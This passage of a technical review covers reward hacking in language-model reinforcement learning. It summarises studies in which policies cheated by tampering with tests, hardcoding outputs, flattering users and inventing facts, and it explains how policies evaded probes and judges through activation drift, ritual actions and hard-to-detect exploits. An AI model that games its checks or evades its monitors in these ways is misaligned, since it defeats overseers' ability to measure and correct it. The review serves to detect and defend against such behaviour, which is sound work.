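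However, the penalty can also be too large. A rule check that makes no mistakes never penalises a compliant policy, but a classifier's false positives cost every honest attempt fP on average. If the policy can find a response that does nothing useful but never gets flagged, honest work has to score higher than that response, which requires fP < pR. For the 70% classifier, the penalty must therefore be below 3.5, but deterring cheating requires 4.9, so no single penalty meets both conditions. For the 90% classifier, any penalty between 2.4 and 10.5 meets both.

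A poor classifier can be good enough when the gain from a violation is small. Skipping the account lookup saved the customer-service agent one step, worth 0.02, so with a penalty of 0.5, d only has to exceed f by 0.04. Cheating on tests is much harder to deter because it replaces the skill the task is supposed to teach.

### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a classifier examines 1,000 steps, of which 20 are bad, and it flags 90% of the bad steps and 5% of the good ones. It then flags 18 bad steps and 49 good ones, so only 27% of its flags are correct. If half the steps were bad, as in many test sets, 95% of its flags would be correct.

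The share of flags that are correct also falls as training succeeds. Once the policy has cut its bad steps from 20 to 2 in every thousand, only about 2 flags in 52 are correct, even though the classifier has not got worse. A trainer who counts flags to measure misconduct will then mostly count false alarms.

The low base rate does not affect the deterrence condition. A bad step is still eighteen times as likely as a good one to be penalised, and that difference discourages bad steps. However, the low base rate means that most penalties fall on good steps, which adds noise to every update. If the false alarms fall mainly on one necessary step, the policy may learn to omit it. False alarms also add up over a rollout, as they did in long mathematical solutions, so a policy can lower its penalties by taking fewer steps. This can lead even a policy that never breaks the rule into the inaction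 trap.

### Three tasks with a loophole

Wong and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on three tasks, with ten runs in each main setting. The classifiers scored whole answers rather than steps. The model produced no written reasoning, so the experiments avoided the separate problem that penalising such reasoning can teach a model to hide misconduct rather than stop it.

The coding task used medium and hard programming problems. In the medical task, a patient's question ended with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The policy earned 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's mistake. In the third task, the policy wrote short biographies and earned rewards for accuracy, quality and the number of facts. The number of facts counted double, and the policy learned to invent facts.

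Earlier experimenters often had to prompt a model to cheat or fine-tune it on examples of cheating. In these tasks, models learned to cheat without such help, and in the coding task all ten runs without a classifier ended up cheating. Wong and colleagues count a coding run as cheating if the cheating answers outnumber the correct ones, or if the success rate falls below half of what it was before training.

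The first probe for the coding task was built from other researchers' examples of lying, flattery and deliberate underperformance. The judge received a general description of reward hacking that did not mention the task's loophole. Neither penalty prevented cheating in most runs. Policies trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, and those trained against the probe solved slightly fewer. Both solved far fewer than policies trained without the loophole.

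### Equal accuracy, different results

Two of the judges had almost the same error rates on coding answers before training. Qwen3 235B detected 67.3% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the other answers, and GLM 5.1 detected 67.0% and wrongly flagged 4.2%. Yet policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of problems afterwards, compared with 12.7% for Qwen3 235B. The main difference was that GLM 5.1 lost less of its accuracy during training. Across the four judges that Wong and colleagues tried, the more capable ones generally kept more of their accuracy, but four is a small sample. Letting the judge reason before scoring improved the results for Qwen3 235B and worsened them for GLM 5.1.

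Checking answers with a second judge would have helped less than a trainer might hope, because training against one judge also made others less accurate. In the first three runs against Qwen3 235B, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30–34% on the same answers. The panels described earlier had similar shared faults, but they were meant to confirm correct answers, while these judges were meant to catch cheating.

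The probe failed in two stages. At first the policy moved towards kinds of cheating that the probe had missed from the beginning. Later, once cheating was common, the policy's activations changed so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. Wong and colleagues measured this second effect by scoring each answer twice, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained model's activations scored 0.24 lower on average. An ordinary penalty was enough to cause this shift, although previous work had led them to expect it only under stronger pressure, for example when the probe's output is part of the loss function and the optimiser can follow its gradient directly.

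The shift was concentrated in the layer that the probe read and a nearby one, with none in a much earlier layer, which suggests that the penalty caused at least part of it. Some of the shift could also have come from the reward for cheating. A policy rewarded thousands of times for cheating might come to process it as normal work, and a probe built from examples of deception would then stop responding.

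Better training data helped. Wong and colleagues trained another coding probe on answers from three unmonitored runs, which included this kind of cheating. The probe suppressed cheating both when they repeated those three runs and in seven new ones. Its scores did not drift in the repeats, but in the new runs they fell by 0.32, more than the first probe's had. The policies rarely cheated in the new runs, so a trainer who looked only at the answers would have missed the change.

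An earlier study by the same researchers, *Steering RL Training* (2025), found a probe that worked better than a simulated classifier with random errors. The study used the same loophole, with three runs per setting and half as many training steps. The probe, trained on examples of the cheating, was only 80% accurate during training, but the policies trained against it never cheated in the final evaluation. With a simulated classifier that was 90% accurate, the cheating rate averaged 15%, and one of the three runs ended in cheating. The researchers suggest that the probe was also flagging early signs of cheating, such as failed attempts. Their labels counted those flags as mistakes, though penalising failed attempts is useful. Non-random errors can therefore help if they penalise behaviour that leads to the violation.

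### Weight and threshold

A trainer can strengthen a penalty by raising its weight or by lowering the score at which the classifier flags an action. The most cautious of the probe's three thresholds was the least useful because of its error rates.

| Probe threshold | d | f | d − f | Extra cost of cheating at a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Standard | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 1.24 |
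| Lenient | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1.45 |

At the strict threshold, the probe hardly ever flags an honest answer, but it also misses 87% of the cheating. Cheating adds only 0.37 to the penalty, which is small compared with the gain of 1.95. Penalties with strict thresholds or half the usual weight did not reduce cheating at all, because the policy could earn more reward by cheating than by answering honestly, even without evading the probe.

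Settings with stronger penalties had less cheating. Wong and colleagues measured strength as the average penalty divided by the rest of the reward during the first 20 training steps, before cheating appeared, and found a correlation of −0.65 with cheating across their settings. Stronger penalties also went with more drift in the probe's scores, but this correlation was only 0.24 in magnitude. They conclude that a classifier has to contribute enough of the reward to matter without becoming the main thing the policy learns from.

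Both dangers appeared at the upper end. Under a *progressive* penalty, each answer is penalised in proportion to its score, so even an honest answer usually receives some penalty. With double weight, the average penalty was close to the reward for a correct program, and the success rate collapsed in 40% of these runs. The policy had avoided the penalty by no longer attempting the problems. Such collapses were rare elsewhere, and there were 12 across all 670 runs of the study.

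The other case is easier to overlook because the probe appears to become more accurate while it gets worse at detecting cheating. In one run with the lenient threshold, the policy never cheated, but the probe flagged about 60% of its answers at the start and almost none by the end. When Wong and colleagues tested the probe on stored examples of cheating, its detection rate had fallen from 89% to 48%. The false alarms alone had taught the policy to lower the probe's scores, so the probe would have missed much of any cheating that began later.

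### Screening

*Screening* means dropping flagged rollouts from the training update instead of penalising them. A flagged rollout then has no effect on the policy, so there is no reward for lowering its score. In the coding task, screening with the probe eliminated the drift.

Screening with the probe did not eliminate the cheating. The only cheating answers the policy learns from are those the probe misses, and each of these still earns the full 3.5. Penalising the caught answers can offset that reward enough to make cheating a losing strategy overall. Screening with the judge was no better than a penalty.

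Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to screen out every answer that met their definition of cheating, but cheating still took over in four runs out of ten. An answer counted as cheating only if it successfully replaced the test function and did not also solve the problem. The training data therefore still included failed attempts to replace the function and correct programs that replaced it unnecessarily. Training reinforced those correct programs, so tampering became more common, and so did successful cheating. Penalising the answers labelled as cheating works better than screening them out because it trains the policy against the behaviour.

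In *Steering RL Training*, penalties also prevented cheating better than screening did at every level of classifier accuracy. But when the classifier was inaccurate, penalties did more damage to the policy's programming ability, probably because screening out an honest answer only wastes it, while penalising one teaches the policy to avoid such answers.

### Easier problems and combined changes

Raising p also makes it easier to satisfy d − f > 1 − p, the condition for honesty to be rewarded more than cheating. Wong and colleagues replaced some hard coding problems with the same number of easier ones, which raised the starting success rate from 20% to 49%. Without any classifier, the share of runs that cheated fell from 100% to 60%, and cheating started about 70 steps later. Doubling the length of training hardly changed these results, so the easier problems did more than delay cheating.

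The deterrence condition can't explain the improvement in runs with no penalty, since cheating always earned more there. The likely reason is that, in group-relative training, a passing answer has a smaller advantage when more answers in its group pass. At these starting success rates, the first few cheating answers would have had about half the advantage on the easier set that they had on the harder one. The same effect may explain why Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems.

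Wong and colleagues then combined these lessons in the other two tasks. They lowered the thresholds, added easier problems, and either used a stronger judge or replaced the probe's penalty with screening. The table shows the change in the rate of cheating compared with no classifier.

| Task | Original probe | Improved probe | Original judge | Improved judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | No reduction | −22.4 points | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
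| Biographies | No reduction | −9 points | No reduction | −86.2 points |

The original medical probe could be expected to fail because it detected only 18% of the flattering answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. A penalty of 1 would therefore have reduced the average reward for flattery by only 0.08 relative to other answers, while flattery could gain up to 0.5. The biography probe detected 68% of inventions in the test data, but only about 30% of those that spread during training.

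Training with the improved judge stopped the policy from inventing facts, but the policy didn't learn as much as it could have. Its biographies had an average accuracy score of 0.32, compared with 0.11 without a classifier and 0.49 for policies trained on a reward without the double weight. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed reward hacking without affecting performance. Their medical judge came closest, reducing flattery to the level of a policy trained without the loophole, with no measurable loss of performance. However, that level is a lenient target because the untrained model already flattered patients some of the time.

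### A critic that caught every violation

Li and Shi tested a learned critic in place of their rule check. In simulated customer-service tasks, a 1.7-billion-parameter copy of the policy judged the policy's actions. It caught every violation that the rule check caught, and about 6% of its flags were wrong.

| Source of the penalty | Violations per rollout | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Rule check | 0.38 ± 0.44 | 0.33 ± 0.47 |
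| Critic that changes with the policy | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0 |
| Frozen critic | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0 |

The frozen critic failed in the same way as the changing one, so Li and Shi rule out the changes as the cause and blame the 6%. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the deterrence condition. With one violation per rollout, a critic of this quality raises about one false flag in every sixteen rollouts. Unless each rollout contains very few honest actions, d − f is close to 1, and the critic should deter violations almost as well as the rule check does. The few false flags may have fallen on an action the task required, or the critic may have been less accurate during training than in the test.

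The result could also be due to chance. One fully successful run and two complete failures would produce a mean success of 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47. A method that succeeds in one run out of three will fail three times in a row 30% of the time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the rule check works here or that it beats the critic on success. The difference in violations is more suggestive, but the rule check's results varied widely there too. All three versions also used only penalties, with no credit for complying, on tasks where nearly every rollout failed. Li and Shi's other experiments led to the inaction trap under the same conditions.

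The second test, on the airline help desk, gave a clearer result. The critic predicted which rollouts would fail much better than the hand-written rules did, with an F1 score of 0.63 against 0.23. But using it as a training signal did not help the policy improve. The average reward fell from 0.01 to zero, although training on outcomes alone had worked on the same task.

Li and Shi also found that such critics can barely detect violations of rules that depend on the record, such as whether the agent read a file before overwriting it. Neither stating the rules in the prompt nor using a larger critic helped. These are the violations that a fixed program detects most easily, so a trainer who can write the rule check has little reason to use a critic.

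### Penalties that held

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained a classifier that reads the activations of a coding model, Qwen3-8B, as it writes. They drew on about 133,000 of the model's recorded attempts at problems similar to those used later in training. The prompt permitted shortcuts, such as writing the expected outputs into the program, because the model seldom took them otherwise.

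Their labels marked every attempted shortcut, whether or not it succeeded. This made a large difference when the model could edit the tests. Detectors trained only on successful shortcuts often ranked failed attempts below honest work. For a given problem, they had a 13% to 65% chance of scoring an attempted shortcut above an honest solution, compared with at least 96% for detectors trained on all attempts. Wong and colleagues' screening experiment failed because of the same difference between attempted and successful shortcuts.

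Jiang and colleagues then used the classifier's score, between 0 and 1, as a penalty. An answer earned 1 for passing the visible tests, and every answer lost its score multiplied by a weight. The table gives their results on new problems for one version of the classifier, with 16 runs at each weight.

| Penalty weight | What a shortcut with a score of 1 earns | Shortcuts among passing answers | Honest passes among all attempts |
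|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 82% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81% | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 30% | 23% |
| 10 | −9 | 3% | 27% |

An honest failure earns about 0. At a weight of 0.5, a detected shortcut still earns more than that, and more than honest work does on average, so the penalty has practically no effect. At a weight of 1, a shortcut with a score slightly below 1 still earns slightly more than an honest failure. That small advantage mattered because some of the training problems in these runs had faulty tests that only a shortcut could pass, so p was zero and the full reward depended on taking the shortcut. In a separate set of runs without those problems, a weight of 2 was enough to reduce shortcuts to 2–3% of passes.

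When Jiang and colleagues continued six of the runs for longer at a weight of 1, shortcuts disappeared by steps 260–360. With a different probe, which read the model's activations after the model was asked whether it had answered truthfully, shortcuts still made up 51% of passes at that point. Correct honest solutions rose from 3–6% of attempts without a penalty to 16–19% with a strong one, so the penalties did not push the policy into giving up. A shorter test on a 14-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

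A classifier based on the words in the answer failed even at a weight of 10. It had learned from the same kind of labels, and early in training it ranked a shortcut above an honest pass 96% of the time. By step 240 it did so only 14% of the time, which means that honest answers usually received the larger penalty, and shortcuts again made up 46% of passing answers. In the deterrence condition, d − f had become negative, so a heavier penalty would have encouraged more cheating. The activation classifier, which had played no part in this run, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

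A classifier without access to activations also worked as a penalty. It examined the structure of the finished program and the fixed values in it, and kept shortcuts at 1.2% of passes over the same 240 steps. When Jiang and colleagues gave it only the features about fixed values, shortcuts made up 10.5% of passes after just 120 steps.

A classifier can be trained before the policy starts cheating. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built a monitor for a 20-billion-parameter model while the model still solved its coding problems honestly. A second model wrote examples of cheating, honest work, and considering a cheat but rejecting it. They trained the monitor on the first model's activations as that model processed these examples. When they used the monitor to guide reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near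 zero for twice as long as it had taken to become frequent without the monitor. Policies trained with the monitor also solved more new problems honestly than those trained without it. However, Ustaomeroglu and Qu knew in advance which weaknesses in the tests the model might exploit, and the examples covered them.

### A penalty with reliable labels

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) eliminated the classifier's errors. The policy had to combine given numbers into an expression that equalled a target, but it could also edit the file that checked the answer and the file that stated the problem. Any cheating required changing at least one of these files, so comparing them with the originals was enough to detect it.

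The trainers first fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, around 1.2% of which cheated. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate of cheating from nearly zero to 96% in the final evaluation. When the trainers reduced the reward for a cheating answer from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, cheating stayed below 20% and the true success rate kept improving. Larger penalties suppressed cheating more. They also reduced it on two programming benchmarks not used in training, from 38% to 15% of passing answers on one and from 14% to 3% on the other.

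A penalty of 0.25 worked here while Jiang and colleagues' penalty of 0.5 did nothing, which may be because honest answers succeeded more often in Khalifa and colleagues' task. With perfect detection, a cheating answer in that task still earned 0.75, so honest work had to succeed more than 75% of the time to earn more reward. It probably could, since the same policy reached an honest success rate of about 78% when they removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning. In Jiang and colleagues' task, a detected shortcut earned 0.5, but honest answers passed less than a third of the time even under strong penalties. The comparison is loose because Khalifa and colleagues tested these penalties on only one model and honest success was lower early in training. Removing the cheating examples worked better than any penalty, with cheating near zero throughout.

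### Why some penalties held and others failed

The studies differ in so many ways that no single factor can explain all the results. Jiang and colleagues used a larger model than Wong and colleagues, a prompt that invited shortcuts, and penalties of up to ten times the reward for passing. Most of their runs were also shorter, lasting 120 steps rather than 400. Their classifier might have failed in a longer run, as the word-based classifier did before step 240.

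Still, the classifiers that kept working had all been trained on examples of the specific violation they were meant to detect. Wong and colleagues' first coding probe was trained on general examples of deception, and it missed half of the cheating before reinforcement learning began. The probe they trained on real examples from the same task suppressed the cheating. Such classifiers don't transfer reliably to other tasks, though. When Jiang and colleagues moved two versions of their classifier to a different programming benchmark, one scored a shortcut above an honest solution 92% of the time, while the other, which had done better on the original task, did so only 63% of the time.

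The word-based classifier failed even with suitable examples, because it relied on features that usually accompanied a shortcut but that the policy could change while still taking the shortcut. The file comparison in *Countdown-Code* checked for changed files, and the policy could not cheat without changing one. Most learned classifiers fall somewhere between these two cases. A classifier's average detection rate doesn't show where it falls, because the rate covers only the violations the policy commits now, not the ones it could switch to.

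Whether a penalty deters cheating therefore depends on d, the detection rate, for the least detectable violation that the policy can find. Suppose the 90% classifier in the coding task detects only 30% of one rare kind of cheating. That kind earns 3.5 − 0.3 × 3 = 2.6, more than twice as much as honest work, even though the average detection rate remains high. To deter it, the trainer would need a penalty of nearly 10, and false alarms would then reduce the 1.55 that honest work would otherwise earn by more than 60%. If the classifier detected 80% of that kind, a penalty of 2.8 would be enough.

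## Noticing during training that the scorer is being gamed, and repairing it

A training run can go wrong partway through, when the policy finds a violation that the classifier seldom detects. The classifier's scores won't show this, because it scores a missed violation the same as good behaviour. The trainer therefore needs other measurements during training, and a plan for what to change if those measurements show a problem.

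### Signs and how to measure them

| Sign | How to measure it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's score rises while true performance stays flat | Run an independent check on a sample of rollouts, with no reward for passing it | The tasks are too hard for the policy, or the sample is too small |
| Rollouts become much longer or shorter | Count words and steps on a fixed set of tasks | The policy now attempts harder solutions, or has become more efficient |
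| The policy repeats ritual actions | Count commands repeated with no change in between, and stock phrases | Some tests are unreliable and worth running twice |
| Activity falls | Count actions that fetch or change something, and attempts abandoned early | The policy wastes fewer actions |
| Refusals concentrate in one category | Compare refusal rates in each category with the starting policy's | The starting policy refused too little |
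| The judge becomes less accurate | Have people label recent rollouts, and recalculate the detection and false-reject rates | Violations are now rare, so the estimate is noisy |

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a small model on maths problems that it had failed in every earlier attempt. The reward was the product of the step scores from a process reward model. It rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed nearly flat. The flat accuracy is weak evidence of gaming on its own, since the problems were so hard that correct answers stayed rare under every method they compared. The stronger evidence is that many wrong answers received high scores. These high-scoring answers were generally longer than other wrong answers, in both words and steps, and overused certain stock words.

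A second judge not used in training can also expose the problem. The policy trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 from the judge that supplied its reward but 0.03 from another process reward model. A policy trained with Agrawal and colleagues' method averaged 0.20 from the first judge and 0.14 from the second. Both policies answered fewer than 2% of the problems correctly, so the second judge's higher score for their method doesn't show that it produced better mathematics. Judges can also share faults, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than disagreement.

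Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, proposes a simple rule: raise a warning when the pass rate rises on training cases but not on held-out cases. Wahi ran systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions to raise its score. In one instance, agents reached a 100% pass rate by reading stored answers from their environment, although their true pass rate was 68%. The rule needs a reasonably large sample. Most of Wahi's test sets had fewer than 20 cases, so one changed result could move the rate by more than 5 percentage points. With 200 cases and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 points.

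The check also has to stay independent. If a trainer keeps adjusting the run until the held-out score improves, the policy gradually fits the held-out cases too. Keeping a separate set of cases unused until the end avoids this.

Asking the policy whether it cheated is a poor substitute for these measurements. The UK AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently report their attempted cheating when asked, and called it wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

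### An invented training log

Suppose a learned judge penalises the customer-service agent for misleading customers about refunds. Every 100 training steps, people read 200 rollouts and mark the misleading ones.

| Training step | Rollouts the judge flags | Rollouts people find misleading | Share of misleading rollouts the judge flags | Rollouts that recite the refund policy | Refund cases passed to a human |
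|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 90% | 4% | 10% |
| 100 | 17% | 15% | 87% | 6% | 11% |
| 200 | 12% | 14% | 61% | 25% | 19% |
| 300 | 9% | 22% | 25% | 58% | 20% |
| 400 | 6% | 34% | 10% | 81% | 21% |

By step 100, the judge flags fewer rollouts and people find fewer misleading rollouts. The judge still catches most of the misleading ones, so the penalty is working.

At step 200, the number of flags has fallen again, but people find almost as many misleading rollouts as before. The judge now catches 61% of them, down from 87%. Each rate comes from about 30 misleading rollouts and has a standard error of 6 to 9 points, so the drop is probably real. A quarter of all rollouts now recite the refund policy. The trainer should pause the run and read the rollouts that the judge missed. Perhaps the agent quotes the policy correctly and then promises a refund that the policy doesn't allow.

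The agent also passes more refund cases to a human. This may be a separate problem, caused by the judge wrongly rejecting honest answers about refunds, so the trainer should calculate the judge's false-reject rate for refund cases alone.

If training continues, the agent eventually misleads customers more often than it did at the start. A trainer who watched only the number of flags would see it fall by four-fifths and consider the run a success.

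### Testing whether the policy understands its evaluator

A policy may learn how its evaluator works before exploiting it. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for this in a 14-billion-parameter coding model. They rewarded the model when its programs passed an incomplete set of tests, which it could cheat in three ways, such as by returning an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. They also scored the programs on a complete set of tests, which did not affect the reward.

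Each saved version of the model answered three questions about every program in a fixed collection: whether the program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might pass without being correct. All the programs passed the flawed tests without solving the task. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The warning score is the share of programs for which all three answers earned at least 4.

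The model became able to judge correctness at about step 27, predict the test results at about step 47 and explain exploits at about step 103. Sustained cheating, defined as cheating in at least 25% of answers in two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164. The warning score had passed 35% about 40 steps earlier. The score also helped predict later cheating beyond what the current rate showed. When less than 5% of answers involved cheating but the warning score was high, the cheating rate averaged 37% 20 steps later. When 15–30% of answers already involved cheating but the score was low, the later rate averaged 25%.

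The 40-step lead depends partly on the two thresholds, although the order stayed the same with nearby values. The method also requires a collection of known exploits. A more capable model might be able to explain all of them before training starts, so the score would be high from the beginning and give no warning. The share of programs that passed the complete tests peaked near step 100 and then collapsed, so a trainer with a good hidden check might have noticed the trouble about as early.

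Asking the model directly about exploits worked better than reading its reasoning. Nearly a third of the exploit explanations it gave when asked were missing from the reasoning it wrote while solving problems. The model had to assess a given program, which may be easier to do reliably than answering UK AISI's questions about its own conduct.

### Fixed checks that overrule the judge

Once signs of gaming appear, a trainer can try screening or a stronger judge, with the limits already described, or can reduce the judge's authority. Wahi argues for reducing its authority, after an optimiser improved a judge's measured accuracy by deleting its instructions. The judge was supposed to rate software from 1 to 5. Without instructions, it wrote prose with no ratings, and the surrounding program silently recorded a 3 for each missing rating. A constant 3 was slightly closer to the reference ratings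 than the judge's real scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the empty instructions.

In Wahi's revised system, fixed checks examine every proposed change first. A language model judge then grades the changes that pass. It can reject these changes, but it can't approve a change that the checks rejected. The system keeps an approved change only if the measured pass rate does not fall afterwards. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is to withhold the judge's reward from any rollout that fails a fixed check, for example because it edits the tests or leaves the required answer blank.

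Wahi also adds *canary cases*, which no honest agent can pass. For the customer-service agent, a canary could be a request for the balance of an account that doesn't exist, with a made-up figure stored as the expected answer. An agent that returns that figure has probably found the answer file. Passing a canary should earn no reward, or training will reinforce the cheating that canaries are meant to detect.

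Fixed checks take little compute to run, but someone has to write them, and they miss whatever the writer did not foresee. Wahi's evidence is a field report on rewriting instructions, with no controlled comparison and no reinforcement learning. Other work supports using fixed checks as the reward itself. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (2026) reports that fixed step checks beat both outcome rewards and learned process rewards at assessing the risk of bias in medical studies. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a program to score every move in games such as Minesweeper. They warn that an inaccurate step checker will teach the policy misleading behaviour.

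### Penalising rituals and capping step scores

Some requirements are too vague for a fixed check, but a program can still recognise the laziest ways of faking them. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) divided software tasks into stages and scored the agent on whether it achieved each stage's goal. Code checked some goals and a language model judged the rest. They warn that an agent can satisfy the judge by only appearing to do the work, such as by running the same test command several times, without repairing anything, when a stage calls for repeated attempts at a repair.

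The remedy is a set of fixed checks for patterns such as consecutive repetition and commands that do nothing. A flagged step loses reward, but a clean step gains none, so the agent can't collect reward from these checks.

They also keep each stage score smaller than the outcome reward, which is +1 or −1. Achieving a stage's goal adds 0.5 in a successful rollout and 0.2 in a failed one, and missing it subtracts the same amount. A flagged step gets −1, or its ordinary score if that is lower.

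| Rollout | Stage goal achieved | Stage goal missed | Flagged step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Fails | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1 or −1.2 |

Stage scores are capped so that a failed rollout can never score above a successful one, but the cap offers little protection when every rollout in a group fails. The method uses stage scores only in that case and when at least 75% of rollouts succeed. Group-relative training subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so if half the steps at one stage score −0.8 and half score −1.2, their advantages are +1 and −1. A judge that a ritual can fool then has as much influence as a full outcome reward. The penalty for rituals is also weakest when every rollout fails, because a step in a stage that missed its goal scores −1.2 whether or not it is flagged.

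The larger trained model, with 27 billion parameters, solved 77.3% of tasks on TerminalBench 2.1. Across three benchmarks, the trained models outperformed their starting models by 9.89% on average. These gains come from the whole method, so they don't show how much the ritual checks contributed. An agent could evade a check for identical commands by changing an irrelevant option each time, so the list of patterns would need regular updates.

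Fading out step scores, as Li and Shi did with their rule check, limits the scorer's influence over time. This adds almost no overhead and suits scores meant only to speed up learning. It is riskier when the agent can earn more reward by breaking the rule, because the incentive to do so returns as the penalty disappears.

### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

Agrawal and colleagues' method, VeriGate, consults the judge only when every rollout in a group fails. It then gives each step the sum of its own score and all later scores in the solution, and normalises these sums across the group. If some rollouts succeed and others fail, the policy learns from the outcomes alone.

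They tested their gate, the rule for switching the judge on and off, with two ways of combining step scores. The averages here are calculated from their results on six maths benchmarks for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Reward from the judge | Judge always on | Judge on only when all attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Sum of each step's score and later scores | 21.7% | 27.8% |

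Outcome rewards alone averaged 24.8%. Adding the judge lowered that average when it was always on and raised it when the gate restricted it. The gate mattered more than the formula for combining step scores, since even multiplying them worked well with the gate.

The headline improvement of about 20% makes the gains look larger than they are. That figure averages the relative gains on each benchmark, and one benchmark, AMC, rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. The average score rose by 3.0 percentage points for this policy and by 1.6 for a policy with 7 billion parameters. Dr. GRPO, a variant of group-relative training that uses no judge, averaged 26.6% with the smaller policy, only 1.2 points below VeriGate.

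Even with the gate, the judge still has a large role. Before training, the smaller policy failed every attempt on 46% of the training problems, and after one pass through the data with ordinary GRPO it still failed every attempt on 40%. On a harder set, the figures were 83% before training and 78% after.

On those problems, the policy can still exploit the judge by writing longer solutions. Suppose two failed solutions have three and nine steps, and every step scores 0.8. Summing the scores from each step to the end gives 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8 for the short solution, and values from 7.2 down to 0.8 for the long one. The average of all twelve sums is 3.4, so training discourages every step of the short solution and reinforces the first five steps of the long one. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every sum would not affect training. But their proof doesn't cover a judge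 that scores every step slightly higher, because that raises a long solution's sums more than a short one's. Limits on answer length and the outcome rewards on easier problems may have kept this bias small.

The method needs a reliable outcome check, and it can't enforce a rule that the outcome doesn't reflect. For example, if some customer-service rollouts succeed and others fail, the gate turns off the step scores, so a successful agent that skipped the account lookup isn't penalized.

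### Retraining the judge

When a judge loses accuracy, the most obvious response is to train it on the policy's recent output, but the evidence for this is mixed. Wong and colleagues' probe suppressed cheating after they trained it on real examples from the same task, but its scores still drifted in new runs. Huang and colleagues' judge became more accurate after fine-tuning, but also easier to exploit.

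Each time the judge is retrained, the trainer needs to collect new labels and repeat the tests on it. If another language model supplies the labels, it may make the same mistakes as the judge. If the labels come from the hidden check, the trainer needs another hidden check for monitoring. The training set should also keep examples of old exploits, since a judge trained only on recent output could stop detecting them, and the policy could start using them again.

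Rewriting a prompted judge's instructions takes less work, but Wahi tried it for six rounds and the gains levelled off. The only reliable improvement came from fixing the order in which the judge wrote its output.

Training judges through debate is more ambitious. Two models argue for opposite verdicts on the same step, and the judge learns to decide between them. If the customer-service agent claims to have verified a customer, the opposing model can point out that the record contains no lookup, which the judge might otherwise overlook. Debate requires at least two more model outputs for each step judged, and it works only if true arguments are easier to defend than false ones. A judge that can be fooled by confident wording may also side with the more confident debater. Wong and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and Li and Shi did not use debate in their penalty experiments, so the case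 for using it to set penalties is theoretical.

### Repairs that only move the weakness

Beigi and colleagues tested the effect of repairing the scorer after cheating has begun. At about step 180, when the model was cheating on 40% of its answers, they made several copies of it and continued training each with a different reward. For three of the copies, they blocked two of the three exploits. Within 60 steps, these copies were using the remaining exploit in 49–61% of all answers, so they cheated more often than the model had before the repair. Their ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before their use of it did.

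Blocking a known exploit leaves the scorer open to gaming if another exploit remains. Lists of ritual patterns and retraining a judge on the exploits it has just missed have the same limitation. These repairs are still useful when the next exploit is much harder to find or earns less reward. Gating and capping reduce how often the judge's mistakes earn reward, or how much they earn, without correcting the mistakes.

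Another copy received the complete tests as its reward. Cheating fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the warning score stayed at about 73%, so the model could still explain the exploits. When Beigi and colleagues restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained cheating returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 when training started from the original model. After repairing a scorer, a trainer should probably restart from a version of the model saved before the exploit spread, because a policy that already knows the exploit could return to it if the scorer becomes exploitable again. Beigi and colleagues did not test restarting this way.

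### Testing the finished policy

The final test should use checks that weren't used to compute the reward, retrain the judge or choose which version of the policy to keep. For the customer-service agent, people who don't see the judge's scores could read new cases, with results reported separately for each kind of customer and request. The trainer should also test the agent in simulations without the tool blocks and monitors used in training, to see whether it follows the rules when nothing enforces them.

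The test should extend beyond the training task. Across saved versions of Beigi and colleagues' model, the warning score correlated with how often the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding (rank correlation 0.87). Both measures rose during training, so the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other. But coding tests alone would have missed the rise in misaligned answers.

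Outside evaluators can provide checks that a developer hasn't trained against. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using.

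| Model | Share of runs with cheating, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
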